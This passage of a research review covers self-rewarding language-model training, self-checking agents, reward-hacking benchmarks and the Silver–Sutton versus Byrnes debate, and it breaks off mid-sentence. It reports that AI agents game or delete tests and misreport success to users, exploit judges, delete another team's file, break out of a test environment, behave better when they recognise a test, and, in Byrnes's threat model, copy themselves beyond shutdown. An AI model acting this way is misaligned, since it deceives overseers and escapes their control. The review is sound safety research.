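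The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes. At the end of training, two models from the same family agreed on about 80% of the problems. Models from different families agreed on 68%, and on 60% when one of them also received rephrased questions. Across the experiments, gains over self-voting tended to be larger when the models agreed less. A second model is only a partial external check because it cannot reveal a mistake that both models make.

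Rephrasing questions can also help a single model. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), three Qwen models declined sharply when they learned from ordinary votes but remained stable when votes on rephrased versions of each question also counted. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a popular wrong answer whose share of the vote grew with each round, and shows that checking answers with a tool, which provides evidence from outside the model, can correct the error.

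### New ability or more consistent answers

A model rewarded for agreeing with its own votes mostly becomes more consistent. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers on MATH-500 by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from training on known answers. But the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for known answers. The model had mainly learned to give on the first try the answer it would previously have reached by voting.

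Those 2.6 points still suggest that the model learned something new. Before training, its most common answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After training on other problems, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as repeated sampling would produce by chance. One reason for caution is that Wilson and colleagues trained only this Qwen model, and they acknowledge that Qwen models can improve even when their rewards have nothing to do with correctness.

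The evidence from He and colleagues for learning across problems is less convincing. They trained a model separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward solution was usually wrong. After each run, the model solved two other problems it had previously got wrong. But these were the same two it had corrected when trained on them directly, and its most confident solutions to them were already mostly right, so becoming more consistent was enough to fix them.

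Training a model to be consistent can also reduce its ability. Hwang and Hwang used a separate model to pick the best of 32 solutions to each problem. The picked solution was correct 60.3% of the time for the original model, 52.6% after ordinary vote training, and 56.9% after vote training with the bonus for rare answers.

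## Models that score their own open-ended work, 2024 to 2026

Majority voting does not suit stories, advice and other open-ended work, so researchers have a model grade its own writing and then train it on the grades. The writing often improves at first, but long training tends to raise the grades without improving the writing.

### The first self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 conversations written by people and 1,600 examples of graded answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5, using a written rubric that gave one point for each of five qualities, such as relevance, completeness and expert knowledge. Further training raised the probability of the best answer to each prompt relative to the worst. The retrained model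 wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

| Training so far | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| One self-graded round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Two self-graded rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model became better at answering and slightly better at grading. But its answers more than doubled in length, and another language model decided the wins. Such judges often favour long answers, so part of the gain may come from length. Two rounds were too few to show whether the improvement would last, and Yuan and colleagues left open whether their method could lead to reward hacking.

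A model can learn from its own grades if it recognises good work more reliably than it produces it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this with short fiction. They had a model write N stories for the same prompt, compare every pair and pick the story that won most often. If Q is the quality of a story, the gap they looked for is

E[Q of the story picked from N] − E[Q of a single story] > 0.

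GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, rated the picked story above an ordinary attempt more than half the time, even when N was 2. The advantage grew with N and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion. The models could therefore learn from their own choices, at least while those choices matched GPT-5.2's.

### Asking the model whether it is right

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, replace the grading standard with short questions that apply to every task, such as "Is the answer correct?" A judge, which may be the model itself, reads the problem and the solution. The reward depends on the probability it gives to the desired reply, here "Yes":

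r(x, y) = Σⱼ vⱼ Σₖ wₖ log pⱼₖ

Here pⱼₖ is the probability that judge j gives the desired reply to question k about solution y to problem x. The designers choose the weights vⱼ for the judges and wₖ for the questions.

Rentschler and Roberts tried the method on school maths problems, where they could measure accuracy without using it in training. Qwen3-4B-Base judged its own solutions with its current weights, so the judge changed as the model learned. Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as fast as it did in training with known answers.

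They then repeated the experiment and trained far beyond that point. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and had little to do with the problems. Some kept repeating the final answer, and others declared that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Rentschler and Roberts think these phrases exploited a tendency in the judge to agree with whatever it reads.

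The wording of the grading question also matters. In another experiment, the model received the correct answer with each problem during training, but a random answer at test time. Models trained on known answers, or on the question "Is the answer correct?", had learned to justify whatever answer they were given. A third model was trained on a question about whether the whole solution led logically from the problem to an answer, even a wrong one. It largely ignored the false answers and solved over 80% of the problems. Here a self-graded reward came closer to what the designers intended than a perfectly accurate check of the final answer did.

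### How training finds what the judge misses

A made-up example shows why accuracy can rise before it collapses. Suppose 30% of a model's solutions are correct, 69% contain mistakes that the judge usually detects, and 1% contain mistakes hidden behind persuasive phrases. The judge outputs "Yes" with probability 0.9 for correct solutions, 0.1 for those with obvious mistakes and 0.99 for those with hidden ones. In each round, training multiplies each kind of solution's share by that probability, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

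| Round | Correct | Obvious mistakes | Hidden mistakes | Judge's average probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.35 |
| 1 | 77% | 20% | 3% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.3% | 4% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 0.92 |
| 40 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.95 |
| 60 | 9% | 0% | 91% | 0.98 |

In the first few rounds, training removes the mistakes the judge can detect, and accuracy improves quickly. After that, training can act only on the difference between 0.9 and 0.99, which favours the hidden mistakes. A developer who saw only the last column would think the model was still improving.

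This can happen even when the judge is not a copy of the writer, though a copy is likely to repeat the writer's misunderstandings. It can also happen without any intention to deceive. Training reinforces whatever scores highest, so if exploiting a rare flaw in the judge's standards scores slightly higher than good work, the writer will learn to exploit it.

### Grading by rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging work, such as whether a story has a clear plot and convincing characters. It gives a model more guidance than a single question does, but a model can learn to exploit it too. When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a fixed rubric for fiction, the training reward rose almost to its maximum. In the run they plotted, however, the share of stories that beat the untrained model's did not consistently rise.

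They also trained models on one criterion at a time. Performance on that criterion rose steadily for 200 steps, while overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. For example, the judge's score for plot can keep rising while qualities that the criterion leaves out get worse. Models trained on the full fixed rubric also repeated phrases more often, and a few of their stories contained stray fragments of non-English text.

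Models can also raise their scores by praising their own output. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a pair of models to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent's actions. It combined rubric scores with fixed rules in training and had to block outputs that contained self-praise.

Motwani and colleagues' remedy is to change the rubric during training. The model starts with one criterion from a list written by people, and another is added every 100 steps. In the single-criterion runs, overall quality began to decline after about 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the earlier ones split the other half equally, so three criteria have weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

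A frozen copy of the original model does the judging, and it compares stories instead of giving them marks. The reward for story i under one criterion is the share of comparisons it wins against the other stories written for the same prompt:

Rᵢ = (number of stories that i beats) / (G − 1)

With G = 8, a story that beats five of the other seven earns 5/7, or about 0.71.

The model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps of training with this method. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. Their preference is better evidence of improvement than any rise in the model's own reward, because they had no part in the training. Results from automated judges were more mixed. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons but gave them a slightly lower average score, 40.0 out of 100,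 than the untrained model's stories, which scored 40.8.

### A reward with no criteria

Zhong's *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (October 2026) removed the criteria altogether. Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, answered 2,400 prompts. Most were about the model itself, including questions about AI risk and whether it had feelings, and some were moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model what reward it would give, from 0 to 9, and used that number to train it.

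Zhong ran the experiment 60 times, for 600 steps each. In half of the runs, Zhong followed up by simply asking the model to grade its response. In the other half, Zhong used the follow-up question to tell the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. Each prompt appeared once, with 16 answers, and training used GRPO, as in the voting experiments. The rating reply earned a reward only for naming a valid number, so training did not directly encourage higher ratings.

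Before training, the model already rated its own answers highly. When asked to grade 248 of them, it gave a single number for 71, and 42 of those grades were 9. If most ratings are the same, small differences determine which answers training reinforces. This may be why the runs diverged, even though they all started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

All 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some wrote about bliss or love for the universe, one sounded like a Communist Party loyalist, and others produced strings of hyphenated words. The untrained model always identified itself correctly as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba, but trained versions gave identities ranging from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China". Some answers included their own top marks, such as "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10."

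The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. After training, many versions claimed to have feelings or be conscious, and a few claimed to suffer. Zhong found that many of these versions had also learned to answer "Yes" to almost any question, so such claims are poor evidence about what the models are like inside. Filtering out the versions that answered "Yes" too often reduces this problem but does not settle what the remaining claims mean.

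Zhong calls the work a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, so the experiment can't show how much of the drift came from the prompts, the small model or the self-chosen reward. But the rating had no stated purpose, so training had no basis for favouring useful answers over self-praising ones.

### Preference for one's own work

Models may grade themselves generously because they prefer their own writing. Researchers testing this have to separate preference from quality, since a strong model may choose its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem.

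Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score every answer out of 10. They kept pairs whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answer against another model's twice, with the order reversed the second time. Its bias is

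β = ρ − ρ₀,

where ρ is how often it chose its own answer both times. The baseline ρ₀ is how often it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. Subtracting the baseline allows for differences in how consistently the models judge.

| Model | Chose its own answer both times | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
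| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three showed no clear bias.

The quality scores are approximate. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point difference allowed within a pair. When people grouped answers by quality, they agreed with the method on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set of pairs.

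*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that some apparent self-preference may occur because the judge cannot tell which answer is right. A model judging answers to a question it got wrong may choose its own wrong answer, but it might make the same mistake if another model had written that answer. The paper therefore compares how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's.

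Self-preference matters less in self-graded training than when models compete on a leaderboard. All the answers in a group come from the same model, so if the judge adds one point to everything that model writes, the group's average also rises by one point and the answers' relative scores stay the same. A preference for features that only some of the answers have, such as confident phrasing, does distort training.

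Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently, but favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. A judge's preferences can therefore affect which work training rewards, even if the judge has little bias towards its own.

### Changing the judge

Freezing the judge keeps its standards from changing as the writer learns, but it also gives the writer a fixed target to exploit. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with confidence rewards, the model learned to exploit a frozen scorer but not an updated one. Rentschler and Roberts found little difference between frozen and updated judges over a training run of ordinary length, but their updated judge failed when they trained for longer. Neither freezing nor updating the judge removes the blind spots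 it had at the start.

A separate judge may make different mistakes, but training can exploit those too. When Rentschler and Roberts used SmolLM3 or Gemma 3 to judge Qwen's solutions, accuracy peaked and then began to decline. They also averaged the rewards from four judges, Qwen itself and three frozen models from other developers. This made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training because the model learned to produce empty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.

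The evidence for paired comparisons is better, though it varies by task. Motwani and colleagues tested them separately from the gradual rubric. For fiction, the table shows the share of comparisons the trained model won against the original, as judged by GPT-5.2. For health advice, it shows the improvement on the HealthBench benchmark.

| Judging | Rubric | Fiction: wins against original model | Health: improvement |
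|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | All criteria at once | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Marks | Criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Paired comparisons | All criteria at once | 69.6% | not reported |
| Paired comparisons | Criteria added gradually | 73.9% | 14.6% |

For fiction, comparing answers without adding criteria gradually produced about three quarters of the full method's gain over marking each answer on all criteria at once. Adding the criteria gradually gained another 4.3 percentage points, but results varied by more than that, from 73.9% to 81.0%, depending on the order of the criteria. For health advice, adding the criteria gradually helped much more than comparing answers did. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether an answer lists a treatment's side effects, are concrete enough for a judge to mark reliably without a comparison.

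Comparisons help when answers would all receive high marks. If eight stories each score 9 out of 10, the scores give the model nothing to learn from, but comparing the stories still produces a ranking. The ranking does not show whether any of the stories is good, and if the judge is biased toward a stock phrase, the stories that contain it will win. Comparisons also take more compute, since eight stories make 28 pairs to judge for every criterion.

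Judges can also compare answers on one quality at a time. Yang and colleagues had the most biased models choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then decided the winner by majority. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They did not train a model on the resulting verdicts.

### Checking some of the answers

Rentschler and Roberts had more success when they gave the judge the correct answers to some training problems before it decided whether the solutions were right. The model that wrote the solutions was not given these answers, so it could not limit honest work to the problems with a check. With known answers on 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training that had caused the collapse. With 1%, it declined only slightly.

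The logarithm in the reward helps explain why so few checks have such a large effect. In the made-up example, a hidden mistake earns log 0.99, or −0.01, and a correct solution earns log 0.9, or −0.105, so the mistake gains about 0.095 each time. If a judge given the correct answer assigns the mistake a probability of only 0.001, the mistake earns −6.9, a loss more than 70 times as large as the usual gain. If 10% of problems have known answers, correct solutions earn far more on average. If only 1% do, hidden mistakes keep about a quarter of their original advantage, so they spread much more slowly.

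Developers can also use known answers to decide when to stop training, by measuring the model's accuracy on a separate set of solved problems and keeping the version from just before accuracy declines. Rentschler and Roberts note that this avoids the collapse but leaves the judge just as easy to fool.

Another option is to add the model's self-assessment to a checked reward instead of replacing it. In a reading task, Rentschler and Roberts rewarded one model for matching known answers and another for both matching them and judging its answer to be supported by the text. The tests included passages that contradicted common knowledge, where the model was supposed to follow the passage:

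| Training | Passages that contradict common knowledge | Average on ordinary reading tests | DROP, one of the ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 32.8% | 33.3% |
| Known answers | 61.8% | 62.1% | 50.7% |
| Known answers and self-assessment | 70.4% | 57.0% | 24.2% |

The self-assessment made the model more faithful to unusual passages but less accurate on ordinary ones. The model did worse than before training on DROP, which requires reasoning about details across a paragraph. This happened even though every training question had a known answer, because the self-assessment counted as much as the check against those answers.

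External checks on stories and advice usually rely on people, whose time is expensive and who often disagree about quality. The result with 1% of answers suggests that people might need to judge only a small sample, but Rentschler and Roberts obtained it on maths problems with whole-number answers, where the check is never wrong. A human reader with the model's bias towards confident prose would miss the same faults as the judge.

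## Language-model agents that set their own tasks and tests, 2023 to 2026

A language-model agent can define its own criteria for success in words. When asked to add a feature to a program, it typically lists the steps, chooses a check for each one, and moves on when it decides the check has passed. The check may be a coded test or the model's own assessment of the result.

An agent's checks on its own work can steer it without any training. The model's weights stay the same throughout the job, and a verdict matters only because it becomes part of the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The agent usually tries again after a "fail" and goes on to the next step after a "pass". A bad check can therefore spoil one job without making the model worse at the next, unless the agent saves the result for later use or developers train the model on it.

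### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an early agent of this kind. It plays Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 proposes each task, with instructions to discover as many different things as possible and to avoid tasks that are still too hard. Its prompt also lists the agent's possessions, its surroundings and the tasks it has already completed or failed.

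GPT-4 then writes a program for the task, runs it in the game and revises it in response to errors, such as a message that the agent is two planks short. A second copy of GPT-4 receives the task and the agent's current state and checks whether the task is complete. If the check passes, the program goes into a skill library, where later programs can reuse it, much like an option in reinforcement learning. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it requests a different task.

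Approved programs stay in the library after the task ends. If the second copy of GPT-4 approves a program that doesn't work, later programs may build on it, even though no weights have changed.

Wang and colleagues could judge Voyager by what it obtained in the game. Within 160 rounds of prompting, it found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents they tried. It made its first wooden tool after six rounds on average, compared with 92 for AutoGPT, the only other agent to make one. The comparison somewhat favors Voyager, because the other agents were designed for text tasks and the researchers had to adapt them to the game.

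Voyager also attempted four unfamiliar tasks, such as crafting a compass, in a new world where it started with no possessions. It completed each task in all three attempts. AutoGPT completed none by itself, but with Voyager's library of programs it completed three of the four at least once. Many of the programs that GPT-4 had approved must therefore have worked.

### Weak tests and gamed tests

An agent that writes its own tests can pass them with faulty code and without cheating. Suppose it has to write a function that finds the median of a list:

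```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2      # the agent's own test
```

The test passes, but the function is wrong for lists with an even number of entries, where the median is the average of the middle two. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3 instead of 2.5. The agent overlooked this case in both the code and the test.

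Now suppose the designers wrote the tests and included both lists. An agent could game them with a function that recognises these two lists and returns 2 and 2.5 without calculating anything. It could also tamper with the tests by deleting the one it fails. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems that allow both. The researchers looked for cheating with extra tests hidden from the agent, a language model as judge, and a check for edited test files. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Failing a hidden test also doesn't prove cheating, since the honest but faulty median function would fail it too.

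The two problems need different fixes. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, reduced cheating by 87.7% by making the test environment harder to exploit. That would not help with the median function, where the agent needs better tests or someone else to write them.

The line is less clear in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of tests. It removed one that kept failing, noted the removal in its private reasoning, and told the user that the tests had been converted. The research organisation Transluce examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2%. That figure does not include agents that honestly relied on a weak test.

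### Training on the agent's own verdicts

A weak test does more damage if developers train the agent on every job that passes. Suppose 30% of the agent's programs are correct and 60% of its tests are so weak that any program passes. The remaining tests pass only correct programs, and weak tests are equally likely for correct and incorrect programs.

Out of 100 jobs, 72 pass: 60 with a weak test, and 12 with a strict test and a correct program. Among those 72 jobs, 60 have a weak test (83%) and 30 have a correct program (42%). If training turns these shares into the agent's new habits, and the process repeats, the result is:

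| Round | Weak tests | Correct programs | Jobs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 72% |
| 1 | 83% | 42% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 46% | 96% |
| 3 | 96% | 48% | 98% |
| Limit | 100% | 50% | 100% |

Accuracy improves but never gets past 50%, because wrong programs pass too once nearly every test is weak. If the agent instead starts with 60% correct programs and 30% weak tests, accuracy approaches 100% and the share of weak tests stops at 50%. The pass rate, shown in the last column, is identical in both cases, so developers could not use it to tell them apart.

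Developers often train agents on tests the agents did not write, and those tests can also reward the wrong behavior. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) notes that when a model cheats successfully during training, the training strengthens its tendency to cheat.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a project involving the company Sakana AI, describes an agent that chooses improvements to itself. It is named after Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and measures the result.

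The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model with frozen weights and a short program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent reads the logs of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes one new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The system then runs the new version on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

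After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The gains came from changes such as better editing tools, not from training the model. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, or when each new version had to build on the latest one.

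The agent sets its own tasks, but the designers' benchmark determines which versions do well, and the agent cannot change how the archive works. Eureka had a similar arrangement, in which GPT-4 wrote rewards and a separate task score ranked them. This arrangement works only while the agent cannot manipulate the score. In one case, an agent raised its score by defeating the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault. Everitt and colleagues would class this as tampering, because the agent broke a condition the designers relied on when they trusted the score. Since the system favours high scorers as parents, a version that defeats the check would tend to leave more descendants than one that tries to fix the fault and fails.

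Later systems have changed how the search works and how much of it the agent controls. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole lineages of agents are. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. This gives the search more freedom, but the designers fix fewer parts of the system.

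### Delegating to other agents

An agent that splits up a job can also give the pieces to other agents. These agents follow written instructions, unlike the manager and workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning, which learn their roles from rewards. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team is as careful as a single agent on the same model.

The agents' main task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal if missed. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the safety goal required treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, or at least $1,080 per patient averaged over all 100.

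In the basic team, a project manager divided the work into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coders, who could not message one another. The team's programs caught fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. A model's gap on this task was a poor guide to its gap on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

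Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. A coder that finishes its module has done what the manager asked and may never run the whole program on real patients. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete system or discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. In the table, the first column of figures shows each arrangement's gain over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught. The second shows how much of that gain remains after adjusting for whether any agent tested the system, found harm and tried to fix it.

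| Arrangement | Gain over basic team | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, and it was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The document hardly changed how often agents tested the system, and Srinivasan and colleagues think it simply made each coder more cautious. Using both the safety lead and the document was most reliable. Having coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system.

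The adjustment shows a statistical association. The measurements behind it may be biased, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew how each run had turned out when it recorded the agents' behaviour from the transcripts, although it had to quote evidence. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. The teams were also making a different trade-off, since a program that treats fewer patients saves money. All the models were Anthropic's.

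Reward hacking can also spread between agents during a job, again without training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems where agents had no submissions to look at. The rate there was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

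### How often agents cheat now

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched on 1 December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary agent tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
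|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than gaming a test as cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, and this counted because it crossed a boundary. The estimates are also rough, ranging from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

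On this benchmark, newer models from the leading companies cheat less. Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5, and all the Gemini 4 models have rates below 20%, far below that of Gemini 3.8 Flash. Results from earlier in 2026 were much worse. Rogero cites the evaluation group METR, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one benchmark. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a British government test had cheated on cybersecurity tasks. These tests differ too much from Gray Swan's to show how much cheating has fallen. The studies Rogero reviews also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more or less often.

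A single case can also be serious even when the rate is low. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find a way to cheat on the test.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on another benchmark and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although Gray Swan gives them the same score. In one scenario designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a few days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but they suggest that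 Fable 5.2 may cheat more often in ordinary work than in tests it can recognise.

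## The argument over capable agents that adapt their own rewards, 2018 to 2026

When a coding agent writes a weak test and passes it, the damage is usually limited to one job, and someone can inspect the code afterwards. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, want to build agents that learn from their own experience for years, with a reward that changes over time. In 2025 they sketched how user feedback could keep correcting such a reward. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, replied that this approach would fail for an agent capable enough to plan around its users. The dispute draws on older ideas about how an agent should treat its reward, and two experiments from 2026 are relevant to parts of the dispute.

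### A reward built from measurements

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that human judgement limits what an agent can discover. If an expert scores a cake recipe before anyone bakes the cake, the agent cannot learn that an odd-looking recipe tastes good. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it. Exam results, heart rate, sales and carbon dioxide levels could all be used as rewards.

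No single measurement covers everything users might want, so a neural network selects and combines measurements. It takes the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and outputs one number, the reward. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation on two levels, like Zheng and colleagues' method, but with user feedback as the top-level goal and measured signals at the lower level.

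Suppose a fitness coach earns one point for every thousand steps its user takes and one for every hour of sleep. A punishing routine of 25,000 steps and five hours of sleep earns 30 points a day, while a sensible one of 10,000 steps and eight hours earns 18. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network cuts the reward for steps to a tenth of a point per thousand. The punishing routine now earns 7.5 points and the sensible one 9, so the coach recommends the sensible one instead.

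Silver and Sutton expect that many misaligned rewards can be corrected by trial and error. In their example, signs of human concern would change a paperclip-making agent's reward before it used up the Earth's resources, much as people revise a target when they see others gaming it. They add that an agent that keeps learning can notice that it is causing distress and adapt, and that the time needed for real-world experiments may slow self-improvement. They acknowledge that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that less human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret.

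Both researchers have since started new ventures. In January, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver was founding a company, Ineffable Intelligence. Investors valued it at $5.1 billion when it had no product, revenue or public roadmap, according to The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence*. Sovereign AI (2026), a UK government body, announced an investment in April, and Kahn (2026) reported that Silver had brought in six more cofounders by September. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write for the investor Sequoia that the company is building a "superlearner" that will learn everything from its own experience, without pre-training or imitation. Sutton left the AI company Keen in July to start a lab, according to Constantin's (2026) *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack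 to start his own AI lab*.

### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that the most powerful agents will learn mainly from experience, but expects this plan to produce agents that do not care whether people live or die. Byrnes first argues that agents could manipulate the measurements behind their rewards. The fitness coach could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. If the tracker records 60,000 steps and the user sleeps for eight hours, the coach earns 68 points under the first reward and 14 under the corrected one, in both cases more than either honest routine earns. Lowering the weight on steps further does not help, because any positive weight puts the paint shaker ahead of sensible training. The coach might also drug the user to lengthen their sleep, and an agent rewarded for Spanish exam results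 could bribe the examiner.

User feedback is also a measurement, and a capable agent could obtain a high satisfaction rating by force. Byrnes imagines a reward network that sets a weight for each of 100 signals. If every combination of weights rewards some dangerous plan, even a sophisticated method of choosing the weights cannot find a safe combination.

An agent compares plans using its value function, a learned forecast of future reward, because it cannot collect the reward for a plan it has not yet carried out. The forecast is roughly right in familiar situations but may be badly wrong about a new kind of plan. Usually the agent tries the plan, receives the actual reward and corrects the forecast. If the agent's plan was to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function, the correction comes too late.

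Developers already handle both kinds of fault by watching what an agent does, switching it off, changing the reward and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable agents. It stops working once an agent can foresee that its developers will intervene and can plan around them. It might behave well, for example, until it has secured a copy of itself that nobody can switch off. Silver and Sutton's paperclip example assumes that people notice the problem while they can still change the reward.

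Byrnes is less worried about the language models of 2025 because they got most of their behaviour from imitating human text, and most people care about others to some degree. An agent that learned only from reward would care about people only if its designers found a reward that made it do so, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write one. If Ineffable builds the superlearner that Huang and Lin describe, this part of the objection will apply to that agent.

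### Judging plans by the present reward

Whether an agent wants to edit its reward function depends on which reward function it uses to compare plans, as Everitt and colleagues showed in their 2019 work on reward tampering. Let Rₜ be the reward function in place at time t and sₜ the state of the world. An agent that plans at time k in the usual way maximises the expected value of

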